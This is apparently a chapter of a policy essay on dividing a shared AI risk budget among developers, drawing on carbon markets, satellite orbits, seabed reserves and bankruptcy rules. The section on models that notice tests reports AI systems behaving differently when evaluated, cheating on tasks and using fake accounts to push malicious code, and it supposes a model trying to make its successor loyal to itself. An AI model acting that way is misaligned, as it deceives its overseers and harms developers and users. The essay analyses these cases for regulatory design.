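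### Scoring the companies' promises

One attempt to compare companies shows that a usable measure is still a long way off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave equal weight to four areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

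| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 17% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

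The median company score is 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so most could improve substantially by copying others. Existing best practices are weakest in risk analysis, the area a risk budget depends on most, where they would score only 28%.

If a regulator divided 100 units in proportion to the overall scores, Anthropic would get 14.8, G42 (a company in the United Arab Emirates) 10.5 and Google DeepMind 8.7. But the scores rate written frameworks, which a developer may not follow. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share test results. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework. Another rating, by AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it looked at more than the frameworks. Google DeepMind's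 share would be four times Meta's under that rating, but slightly smaller than Meta's under the framework scores.

If safety scores determined shares, companies would hire people to write better safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues count five companies as the frontier, but a company outside that group scored highest on 24 of the 65 criteria. One explanation they offer is that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they promise. Companies would find it harder to exaggerate the results of outside tests, but all 12 companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

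### Models that notice the test

A newer problem with tests is that models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its latest findings on this in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. That undermines safety cases that depend on catching a model misbehaving.

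A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving any differently. Anthropic's audits use tools that read a model's internal states to measure the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

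A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2, the version of the same model for general release, from 34% of runs to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one unusual setting, and peralice calls it very tentative.

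Experts also disagree about how to interpret good results. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the evaluation company Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments.

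An error of this size would make the third design fail. Suppose A's model appears five times safer in tests than it is in use, about the same ratio as in the cheating experiment. The regulator measures 0.6 units per point of use instead of 3, and concludes that 24 units will cover everything A does. It gives A 24 units, D 10, B 58.7 and C 7.3, for a total of 100. But A is still causing 120 units of risk, so the actual total is 196.

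The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to leave safety margins when they decide that a risk is acceptable, as Apollo Research (2026) explains. A regulator could likewise multiply every measured risk by five. In this example, that would restore A's true figure and bring the real total down to about 74 units. But A's share would rise from 24 units to 67, while B's would drop from 58.7 to 20 and B's use from 29 points to 2, which would penalize honest B for A's misleading model. A better rule would vary the margin with the quality of the evidence and apply a larger one to a model that behaves differently when someone mentions a test.

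Evidence of danger is also more reliable than evidence of safety. Cheating in a test shows that a model can cheat, but a model may behave well only because it has detected the test. This favours the entry test over finely graded shares, since a regulator can exclude a developer for a bad result without deciding whether another developer deserves 33 units or 50.

### Outside assessors

The AI Futures Project has the most developed proposal for judging safety directly, which is the most demanding of its options for pacing AI. The government would require several independent organisations, with the same access as employees, to estimate the risk each frontier company will create over a specific future period. The regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and enforce a maximum such as the 1% a month discussed earlier. The proposal limits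 each company's risk separately, but a regulator could use the same estimates to divide a total risk budget among companies.

The main attraction of rewarding demonstrated safety is that companies would gain from anything that actually lowers risk. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. The company ought to withdraw the model and wait until it has good safeguards. A limit on computing power would only slow the company down, whereas assessors could give it credit for withdrawing the model and waiting. They could also reward it for using a costlier design whose reasoning people can follow, or for putting a named person in charge of withdrawing dangerous models. According to the project, a constant limit on research computing provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Assessors could ask for more caution later, when speed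 is most dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research.

All this depends on the assessors. The project acknowledges that existing outside reviews are inadequate, and that one by the evaluation organisation METR contains no numerical estimates of risk. Companies would press assessors to agree that their models were safe. A system that scores the next few months might also do little to encourage research that takes years to produce results.

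The project's own worry about government is at least as serious. A limit on computing power applies to every company, and an official who lets a favourite exceed it leaves evidence. But nobody can prove that a risk estimate was biased, because it is a judgement. Using the same assessor weights for every company doesn't solve this. Suppose one assessor puts A's risk at 60 units and B's at 120, and another puts A's at 120 and B's at 60. With equal weights, both companies come out at 90. A government that preferred A could give the first assessor 80% of the weight for both companies, which would put A at 72 and B at 108.

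Favouritism does more damage when the estimates determine how a fixed budget is divided. If each company has a separate limit, a lenient estimate for A doesn't affect B's limit, but under a shared budget it can reduce B's share. A government could reduce the danger of favouritism by setting the weights before it sees any estimates, keeping them fixed for several years, and publishing the assessors' reasons. If states X and Y shared a budget, each would need to appoint some of the assessors, who might disagree along national lines.

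### When success tightens the target

A regulator will want to lower its targets as technology improves. But if a developer's own success lowers its next target, the developer has a reason to hold back or hide some of that success. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it also arises when a baseline keeps updating.

Suppose a developer with 40 units could do the same work with 30 by adding a safeguard that costs $600 million a year. If it keeps all 40 units for five years, the 10 spare units are worth $1 billion a year, and it gains $2 billion after paying for the safeguard. If the regulator cuts its share to 30 after one year, it earns $1 billion from the spare units but pays $3 billion for the safeguard over the five years, so it loses $2 billion. A developer that expects the cut is therefore better off not adding the safeguard.

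The EU tightens its emissions benchmarks slowly. It has to revise them every five years to keep up with technical progress, as Cyprus Mail's *EU emissions trading system updates to reward most efficient industrial firms* (2026) reports. According to López Hernández, plants' emissions in 2016 and 2017 determined the benchmarks for 2021–25, and those in 2021 and 2022 determined the ones for 2026–30. A plant that became cleaner in 2023 therefore can't tighten the benchmark before 2031. The latest revision uses reduction rates of 0.3% to 2.5% a year over an extrapolation period that EUR-Lex gives as 20 years, so the full reduction ranges from 6% to 50%.

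Companies and governments fought the new values anyway. Free allocation in 2026 was due to fall by more than 16% on average from its 2021 level. Italy, Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania asked for a freeze, and energy-intensive companies asked for no more than the minimum cut. The new values passed in June 2026 with support from 17 of the 27 member states. Industry will still receive free allowances for about 75% of its emissions on average, according to Eurometal's *European Commission publishes delayed, lower ferrous ETS benchmarks*. So a ratchet can pass despite lobbying, at least when it leaves most free allowances in place.

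Such a benchmark would be harder to manage with four AI developers. One factory among fifty has little effect on the average of the best tenth, but D alone sets the AI benchmark. If D halved its risk per point of use, the next benchmark would also halve, and D would again have only what it needed. The regulator could instead base each developer's benchmark on the others' results. D's benchmark would then be B's 2 units per point, and D would keep the gain from its own progress. Four developers might still agree not to improve too quickly, which would be much harder for hundreds of factories.

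Fixing targets for five years weakens the ratchet, but AI changes far more in five years than steelmaking does. A reasonable compromise is to announce a falling budget in advance, for example 100 units now and 80 two years from now, so that the cut doesn't depend on whether any particular developer improves.

### The price of openness

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. No regulator could convert those ratings into units of a risk budget, but they clearly showed that the estimate had risen. Anthropic did not lose a share of any budget by publishing the change.

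Under the third design, if B disclosed an incident and the regulator raised B's assessed risk from 2 units per point of use to 3, B's share would fall from 50.2 units to 41.1. B would lose about $900 million a year, and most of the units it gave up would go to A. The AI Futures Project already doubts that companies will volunteer details of incidents, because doing so isn't in their competitive interest.

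The regulator could punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself. If it discovers one hidden incident in four, B must lose more than 36 units when caught, four times what it loses by reporting the incident. That is most of B's share, and a government might hesitate to take so much from a company that millions of people rely on. Raising the chance of discovery, by protecting whistleblowers and giving assessors access to internal records, would be more practical. The regulator could also let a company keep its units for a fixed period after it reports an incident, provided it corrects the fault.

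Developers would also have less reason to share safety methods. If B taught A how to get from 3 units per point to 2, A and B would each end up with 42.4 units, so B would lose almost 8 units by making its rival safer. The benchmark avoids this problem as long as D sets the rate, because B's share stays at 40 whatever A does. A regulator using the third design would need to reward developers for methods that others adopt, perhaps with extra units.

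Developers can also choose which tests to take. The journalist Paul Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Companies may have good reasons to skip a voluntary test. But if results determined shares, the regulator would have to choose the tests, since developers would otherwise prefer the ones they expected to pass.

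### Can large developers simply afford more evidence?

If the regulator uses wider safety margins where evidence is weak, a developer can reduce the units counted against it by producing better evidence. Suppose two developers each cause 10 units of risk. One has funded enough research to narrow the estimate to between 8 and 12, while the other can only show that its risk lies between 5 and 30. A cautious regulator that uses the top of each range will count 12 units against the first developer and 30 against the second.

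Much of that research costs the same whatever the developer's size, so, like other compliance costs, it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. At one cent each, the 3 billion clean tests mentioned earlier would cost $30 million. Large developers also get some evidence at no extra cost from ordinary use. A's model is used four times as much as D's, so A can observe four times as much of its model's behaviour in ordinary work, where the model is less likely to detect signs of a test.

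Larger companies didn't consistently get higher framework scores. G42 scored higher than Google DeepMind, and Microsoft and Amazon only matched the median. But Stelling and colleagues left out research papers and model cards, partly because larger companies publish more of them. If a regulator accepted everything developers submitted, larger companies would have an advantage.

The body dividing the budget could run the same tests on every applicant's models, fund them with a levy on revenue, and ignore any extra material except evidence of danger. Small developers could also rely for a while on the easiest safety case, which is that their models are too weak to do serious harm. Safety cases become expensive to make as a developer nears the frontier, which is also when it first needs a substantial share. This kind of testing can't be used for a developer that hasn't yet built its model.

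## What should be held back for newcomers?

A developer that hasn't built its first model has no past risk, no users and no safety record, so most ways of dividing the budget give it nothing. Under grandfathering, A, B, C and D hold all 100 units. A fifth developer can start only by buying units from the companies it wants to compete with, and they can refuse to sell. Under equal shares, it would get units, but only when the regulator next divides the budget.

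The usual remedy is a reserve, part of the budget that the regulator keeps for latecomers. If it keeps 10 of the 100 units, the incumbents divide the other 90, and each gets 0.36 units instead of 0.4 for every unit of risk it causes today.

| Developer | Grandfathered share | With a reserve of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 43.2 |
| B | 32 | 28.8 |
| C | 16 | 14.4 |
| D | 4 | 3.6 |
| Reserve | 0 | 10 |

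A gives up 4.8 units, worth $480 million a year at the price assumed earlier. If nobody uses the reserve, the total risk falls to 90 units and the benefit falls from 336 points to 302. If a newcomer uses all 10 units and produces more than 3.36 points per unit, the total benefit rises above 336. B and D do better than that today, but A and C don't.

### Exempting small developers

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 use a $500 million revenue cut-off to exempt small developers from their main duties, but the cut-off doesn't give those developers a share of a total. Under a risk budget, a similar exemption would allow total risk to exceed the ceiling. If developers that cause up to 10 units of risk each didn't count, ten of them could add 100 units to the incumbents' 100. A newcomer that receives units from a reserve has to pass the same tests as everyone else, and its risk counts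 toward the total.

Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, at $32 billion the next year, when it had no product. A company like that could train a frontier model long before it earned $500 million.

### Europe's reserve for new plants

The EU's carbon market keeps a New Entrants' Reserve of free allowances for plants that open after the main allocation. According to the European Commission's *Report on the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), the reserve held 331.3 million allowances at the start of 2021, about 12% of the free allowances planned for the next five years. Of these, 200 million came from a separate reserve that takes surplus allowances off the market, and the rest were left over from 2013–20.

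Existing plants use this reserve too. A plant whose output grows by more than 15% can draw extra allowances from it, and one whose output falls by more than 15% loses some. Between 2021 and 2025, the pandemic and the energy crisis cut production so much that free allocation was 171.5 million allowances below plan. Shrinking and closing plants therefore returned more allowances than new and growing plants took out.

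Unused allowances attract other claims. In July 2026 the Commission proposed an "Investment Booster", which would spend 400 million allowances on cleaner industrial technology from 2028 to 2030. A month earlier, Energy Connects' *EU Designs €30 Billion Carbon Market Tool to Avoid Permit Deluge* had reported that the allowances would come from the New Entrants' Reserve and a buffer of free permits. Graichen, Gores and colleagues note in *Out of balance* (2026) that 200 million allowances would stay in the reserve. Still, much of the booster will probably go to existing factories. An AI regulator should expect the same pressure from A and B if its reserve goes unused for a few years.

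### An orbital position for every country

A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one point on the equator, which makes it useful for broadcasting, but neighbouring satellites on the same frequencies interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates who uses which position. Traditionally, a country that filed first was protected from interference by those that filed later. Poorer countries feared that the good positions would be taken before they could afford a satellite.

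In 1988 the ITU's members adopted a plan for some of the frequencies "to guarantee in practice, for all countries, equitable access" (ITU, *Fixed Satellite Plan*). Each country got a position and 800 megahertz of bandwidth to serve its own territory, whether or not it had a satellite. Few have used them. In the plan's lower frequencies, ITU (2023) marks only nine national allotments as converted into assignments for a satellite network. Six belong to France and its overseas territories, and the others to Bulgaria, Israel and Romania. One likely reason is that a satellite serving a single small country rarely pays for itself.

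A separate plan for satellite broadcasting shows how a reserved position can lose its value while nobody is using it. Countries could add networks beyond their national positions, and the ITU often counted a neighbour's silence as consent. By 2023 there were 115 extra networks outside the Americas. Luxembourg, home of the satellite operator SES, had 14 of them, and no country in sub-Saharan Africa had any. Uganda's position started with a small margin of safety against interference, but by 2023 the interference was more than a hundred times too strong. The ITU let 55 countries apply for replacement positions, and 41 got them. According to the ITU, since 2023 a new network has needed a country's explicit agreement before degrading that country's position beyond a set tolerance.

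Outside these plans, first-come filing continued, and it encouraged speculation. Around 1990 Tonga, with about 100,000 people, filed for 16 positions. After other satellite users objected, it kept only some of them, which it leased to foreign companies. Other governments filed for "paper satellites" that nobody launched. The ITU responded by asking for evidence that a project was real. According to the ITU, a country has eight years to bring a filing into use in the planned frequencies, with up to three more if a launch fails. Despite such rules, Rwanda filed for more than 327,000 satellites in low orbit in 2021.

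### Seabed reserved for developing countries

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea has a clever way of filling a reserve. A developed country seeking to explore for metal-rich nodules on the international seabed must propose an area big enough for two mines and split it into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority (2024), which licenses the exploration, gives one part to the applicant and puts the other in a "site bank" for developing countries. The applicant doesn't know which part it will get, so it has little reason to make one worse than the other.

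The authority later let applicants for two other kinds of deposit offer a future stake in a joint venture instead of an area. Every applicant for the first kind and three of the four for the second chose the stake. Companies evidently prefer promising a future share to giving something up now, so contributions to an AI reserve should be compulsory.

By 2024 applicants had contributed about 1.39 million square kilometres of nodule areas, and the authority had allocated 502,411 of them:

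| Sponsoring state | Reserved area (km²) |
|---|---|
| Kiribati | 74,990 |
| Jamaica | 74,916 |
| Nauru | 74,830 |
| Tonga | 74,713 |
| China | 72,745 |
| Cook Islands | 71,937 |
| Singapore | 58,280 |

China and Singapore hold 26% of the allocated area, although they had little need of help. Part of China's share came from blocks that another Chinese organisation had contributed.

Nauru, a small island state, told the authority in its *Proposal to seek an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2010) that it, like many developing states, did not yet have the technical and financial capacity to mine the seabed, so it sponsored a company. *Deep Trouble*, a campaign report, describes how the Canadian company DeepGreen, now called The Metals Company, gained contracts through "ostensibly local entities" sponsored by Nauru, Kiribati and Tonga. Those three contracts cover 45% of the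 allocated area.

Nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially, because the authority hasn't finished its mining rules. Greenpeace International's *Corporate capture of the deep sea* (2026) accuses The Metals Company of trying to start without those rules, in breach of international law, and of suing the authority over an investigation. The company is seeking permission from the United States, which never joined the convention. Fuatai of the broadcaster RNZ Pacific reported in 2025 that Nauru's new contract promises it payments if the company mines under the American system. Fuatai's source was a lawyer for a group that opposes such mining. So the reserve may bring Nauru some money, but it also gave a foreign company a way into the areas set aside for poorer countries.

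### Who has the computing power?

The same could happen to an AI reserve, because permission to train a frontier model is useless without chips. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computers to do it will cost $20.6 billion. They also estimate how the world's AI computing power was divided in late 2025. The 2031 forecast is from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future.

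| Region | Late 2025 | 2031 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | a bit under 70% |
| China | 15% | about 15% |
| Europe (EU only in 2025) | 5% | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 5% | about 11% |

Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 11% by electrical power but only about 5% by chip performance, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. Roughly 70% of the world's people live in the countries in the last row of the table. Most of the growth there will come from a few countries planning huge data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea. A government in W that received 5 units tomorrow would probably have to rent chips from a company in X, or lend that company the units.

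### Designing a reserve

The regulator should base the size of the reserve on what one complete developer needs. Ten units would let a newcomer as safe as D serve 10% of today's world use, or one as safe as B serve 5%. Split among ten start-ups, the same units might not be enough for any of them. The imaginary general model discussed earlier needed 18 units just to build, so a reserve of 10 would have kept its developer out. A larger reserve leaves less for incumbents, but as the budget grows, the regulator can follow the seabed rule and add one unit to the reserve for each extra unit it gives an incumbent.

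Unused units should lapse at the end of the year. If they went back to the incumbents in proportion to their shares, A would gain 4.8 units, worth $480 million, in any year when no newcomer qualified, so it would have a reason to keep newcomers out. A newcomer should also lose its units if it doesn't start work by a deadline. A deadline of about a year would make more sense than one of eight years, which is far too long in AI because it would cover several generations of models.

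Releasing units on fixed dates is predictable, but it can force the regulator to choose among weak applicants in January and turn away a strong one in March. Releasing them whenever an applicant shows a need avoids this, but if units go to whoever applies first, applicants will file before they are ready. The regulator could compare applications twice a year, give units only to those that meet the same safety standard as the incumbents, and hold the rest for the next round. It should ask for evidence of staff, money and access to chips, but not of customers.

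A start-up shouldn't be able to resell its units. Otherwise someone could found a company, collect 10 units and sell them to A for $1 billion, and the market would still have four developers. A ban on resale also has to cover selling the company itself or giving an incumbent control of it.

States need different terms, because a government in W may want protection or income more than it wants a national AI company. It could lend its units for a year at a time but not sell them. This is one reason to have two reserves, and another is that well-funded start-ups in X would empty a single reserve before most governments had applied. The EU's proposed Investment Booster has the same problem, since it would be first come, first served. HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026) reports that the plan sets part of the money aside for poorer member states. To keep countries like China and Singapore out of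 the states' reserve, eligibility should depend on whether a country has a frontier developer or the computing power to support one, not on whether it calls itself developing.

### Would access to models be enough?

The argument against any reserve is that one more frontier developer makes the world more dangerous. A fixed budget partly addresses this, because the newcomer's 10 units replace 10 that the incumbents would have used. But another developer also adds competitive pressure and another place from which someone could steal a model, and the regulator will know less about it than about the incumbents. If a newcomer allotted 10 units actually causes 30, the total rises from 100 to 120. Counting its risk with a wide safety margin for the first year or two would help, though the newcomer would have to run a smaller operation.

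On the other hand, four developers protected from new competitors have less reason to lower prices or improve safety than four that expect a fifth. Leaving room for newcomers also gives excluded states a reason to help enforce the budget, for example by stopping chip smuggling. States that gave up nuclear weapons were at least promised peaceful nuclear technology in return.

Latecomers could instead get guaranteed access to the incumbents' models. For a country that mainly wants better clinics and schools, this is cheaper and safer than building its own models. Abecassis and colleagues, who include a former chief scientific adviser to India's government, warn that relying on foreign models leads to dependence. A foreign supplier can restrict or cut off access, copy sensitive data and keep its best models for itself. Models that anyone can download offer more independence, but their developers'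 governments may block the release of the most capable ones for security reasons. The group proposes that mid-sized powers build frontier models together. This would help a country with almost no computing power less, since it might only exchange one supplier for another.

A regulator could make access harder to withdraw by taking units from any incumbent developer that cuts off W without good cause. But access gives W no say over the risks that developers take. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that American companies and the White House are settling who controls frontier AI in meetings that other countries don't attend. A government that holds even a few units can ask for a seat at those meetings in exchange for lending its units. This bargaining power is a better argument for a states' reserve than the hope that every country will build its own frontier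 model.

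## Can formal division rules settle the matter?

Each way of dividing the budget discussed so far rests on a moral or practical idea, such as equal exposure to danger or the good a developer does. Economists have another method, which is to list the properties (axioms) that any acceptable division should have and then prove which rules have them. If developers and states could agree on a few axioms, they might not need to argue over how many units each deserves.

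The method applies to what economists call a claims problem, in which people ask for more of something than there is, as a bankrupt company's creditors do. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) traces the formal study of such problems to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill. Here *E* is the budget, *cᵢ* is the claim of claimant *i*, and *C* is the sum of the claims, which is greater than *E*. A rule gives each claimant a share *xᵢ* from zero to *cᵢ*, and the shares add up to *E*. If each developer in the four-developer example claims the risk it causes now, the claims are 120, 80, 40 and 10, so *C* is 250, while *E* is 100.

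### A puzzle in the Talmud

O'Neill's paper analysed a case from the Babylonian Talmud, a compendium of Jewish law about 1,800 years old. A man dies owing his three wives 100, 200 and 300, and his estate can't cover the debts. The Talmud gives the answer for three sizes of estate:

| Estate | Owed 100 | Owed 200 | Owed 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

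The first row is an equal division and the last is proportional to the debts, but the middle one is neither. Scholars disagreed for centuries about the rule, and one suspected a copying error. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* (Schecter, 2012) explains the solution that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found in 1985. They used another passage, in which two people hold a garment and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person concedes half the garment, so only the other half is in dispute. They split that half equally, so the first gets three-quarters of the garment and the second gets one-quarter.

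Every pair of wives in the table divides its joint amount this way. With an estate of 200, the first two get 125 between them. The wife owed 100 concedes the 25 she can't claim, the other concedes nothing, and they split the remaining 100 equally, so the first gets 50 and the second gets 75. Aumann and Maschler proved that every claims problem has exactly one division that passes this test for all pairs.

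### Four rules for 100 units

The proportional rule gives everyone the same fraction of their claim:

*xᵢ* = *cᵢ* × *E*/*C*

The fraction here is 100/250, or 0.4, which gives the grandfathered shares of 48, 32, 16 and 4.

Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claim:

*xᵢ* = the smaller of *cᵢ* and α, with α chosen so that the shares add up to *E*

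This gives the same result as equal shares for developers. D gets the 10 units it claims and the other three get 30 each, so α is 30.

Constrained equal losses makes everyone give up the same amount, except that nobody goes below zero:

*xᵢ* = the larger of 0 and *cᵢ* − β, with β chosen in the same way

The developers have to give up 150 units in total, or 37.5 each. D has only 10 to give, so it drops to zero and the other three have to give up 140, or 46.7 each. C has only 40, so it drops to zero too. A and B must then give up the remaining 100, or 50 each, which leaves A with 70, B with 30, and C and D with nothing.

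The Talmud rule combines the last two. If the budget is no more than half of the total claims, it applies constrained equal awards to half of each claim. If the budget is larger, everyone gets half their claim, and constrained equal losses divides the rest of the budget among the other halves. Here the first case applies, because half of the total claims *C* is 125 and the budget is 100. The half-claims are 60, 40, 20 and 5. An equal split would give each developer 25, which is more than the half-claims of C and D, so C gets 20 and D gets 5. A and B split the remaining 75 equally, getting 37.5 each.

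| Developer | Claim | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 48 | 30 | 70 | 37.5 |
| B | 80 | 32 | 30 | 30 | 37.5 |
| C | 40 | 16 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Benefit (points) | | 336 | 380 | 290 | 362.5 |

The constrained equal losses rule would shut down C and D, one of which does the most good per unit of risk, and leave the whole budget to two companies in state X.

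### What the axioms require

In the next table, φ(*E*, *c*) is the list of shares that a rule gives for a budget *E* and claims *c*.

| Axiom | In symbols | Rules that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of equals | if *cᵢ* = *cⱼ*, then *xᵢ* = *xⱼ* | All four |
| Consistency | if some claimants leave with their shares, φ gives the rest the same shares of what remains | All four |
| Budget monotonicity | if *E*′ > *E*, then φᵢ(*E*′, *c*) ≥ φᵢ(*E*, *c*) | All four |
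| Claims monotonicity | if only *cᵢ* rises, *xᵢ* does not fall | All four |
| Composition down | if *E*′ < *E*, then φ(*E*′, *c*) = φ(*E*′, φ(*E*, *c*)) | All but Talmud |
| Composition up | if *E*′ > *E*, then φ(*E*′, *c*) = φ(*E*, *c*) + φ(*E*′ − *E*, *c* − φ(*E*, *c*)) | All but Talmud |
| Self-duality | φ(*E*, *c*) = *c* − φ(*C* − *E*, *c*) | Proportional, Talmud |
| Claims truncation | reducing every claim above *E* to *E* changes nothing | Equal awards, Talmud |
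| No gain from merging or splitting | a group's total share is the same whether it claims together or separately | Proportional |

The first four can't help anyone choose among these rules. The others can, and some of them matter in practice.

Composition is about what happens when the budget changes. Suppose the regulator lowers it from 100 units to 80. It could divide the new budget using the original claims or treat the current shares as the new claims. Under the proportional rule, D gets 3.2 units either way. Under the Talmud rule, the first method gives D 5 units and A 27.5, while the second gives D 2.5 and A 31.7. A regulator that uses the Talmud rule and expects to tighten the budget would therefore also have to settle which method to use.

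A rule is self-dual if dividing the permitted risk gives the same result as dividing the cuts. Constrained equal awards is not self-dual. If the regulator used it to divide the 150 units of cuts, A and B would lose 50 each, C would lose 40, and D would lose 10. That would leave them with 70, 30, 0 and 0, the same allocation as constrained equal losses. Although "equal shares" and "equal sacrifice" sound alike, D does best in the table under the first and worst under the second.

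Truncating claims to the size of the budget matters here because A claims 120 units and only 100 exist. If the regulator first cut A's claim to 100, A's proportional share would drop from 48 to 43.5, but its share under the Talmud rule would stay at 37.5.

Economists have proved that some combinations of axioms are satisfied by only one rule. Thomson reports that constrained equal awards is the only rule that satisfies composition down and pays small claims in full. A claim is small if the budget could pay everyone after all larger claims were cut to its size. D's claim of 10 is small because four claims of 10 total 40, which is within the budget. C's claim of 40 is not, because three claims of 40 and one of 10 total 130, which exceeds it. By a mirror-image theorem, constrained equal losses is the only rule that satisfies composition up and gives small claims nothing.

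The Talmud rule is the only one that satisfies equal treatment of equals, claims truncation, consistency for pairs of claimants, and an axiom called minimal rights first. A claimant's minimal right is whatever would be left after everyone else had received their full claims. The axiom requires that handing out these amounts first and then dividing the rest give the same result as dividing everything at once. In the AI example, every minimal right is zero because the other developers' claims together always exceed 100.

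### Why only the proportional rule is proof against mergers

A company that splits can gain under equal shares, as the earlier case of A dividing itself in two showed. The other rules have similar weaknesses. Here A splits into two companies that claim 60 units each, or B and C merge into one that claims 120:

| Rule | A whole | A split in two | B and C separate | B and C merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
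| Proportional | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Equal awards | 30 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| Equal losses | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Talmud | 37.5 | 50 | 57.5 | 47.5 |

Claimants gain by splitting under the constrained equal awards rule and by merging under the constrained equal losses rule. Under the Talmud rule, they can gain by splitting when the budget is less than half of total claims, as it is here, and by merging when it is more than half.

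O'Neill proved that only the proportional rule is safe from both, provided the rule meets some other conditions. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) lists them. The rule must be symmetric, so that only the claimants' claims matter, and continuous, so that a tiny change in a claim can't cause a jump in the shares. It must also be efficient, meaning it hands out the whole budget, and adding a dummy claimant with a claim of zero must change nothing.

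The reason is fairly simple. If A, C and D merged, their total share couldn't change, so the amount left for B couldn't change either. B's share therefore depends only on its own claim, the total claims and the budget, however the others organise themselves. Let *f*(*c*) be the share of anyone who claims *c*, with the total claims and the budget fixed. If a company with a claim of *a* + *b* splits into two companies with claims of *a* and *b*, their shares must add up to what it had before:

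*f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*)

The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines through zero, so *f*(*c*) is some constant times *c*. The shares must add up to the budget, so the constant is *E*/*C*. Other economists later derived the proportional rule in related ways, as *On proportionality in multi-issue problems with crossed claims* (2022) recounts.

This is the strongest formal argument for proportional shares, but it matters less if a regulator can already count related companies as one, because there is then less danger for the rule to remove. The theorem also assumes that a merged company's claim is the sum of the old ones. Suppose A and B merged, stopped racing each other and reduced their combined risk from 200 units to 150. Their proportional share would fall from 80 units to 75, but it would cover half of their risk instead of 40%.

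### Carbon budgets as claims problems

Researchers have already tried this method on a global limit. Giménez-Gómez, Teixidó-Figueras and Vilella (2016), in *The global carbon budget*, treated four regions as creditors of the atmosphere. The amount to divide was the carbon dioxide the world could emit between 2000 and 2050 while keeping a given chance of staying below 2°C of warming. For the claims, they used a forecast in which every region goes on burning fossil fuels intensively, on the assumption that countries would ask for as much as they could. The claims came to 2,736 billion tonnes. Here is how the four rules divide 1,000 billion tonnes, the limit they associate with a 25% chance of exceeding 2°C:

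| Region | Claim | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reforming economies, mostly in Eastern Europe | 300 | 110 | 250 | 0 | 150 |
| Africa and Latin America | 619 | 226 | 250 | 140 | 283 |
| Rich countries (OECD members in 1990) | 768 | 281 | 250 | 290 | 283 |
| Asia | 1,049 | 383 | 250 | 570 | 283 |

The reforming economies do best under equal awards, Asia and the rich countries under equal losses, and Africa and Latin America under the Talmud rule. Which rule is best for a region can change with the total; if the limit were 1,440 billion tonnes, Africa and Latin America would do best under equal awards instead.

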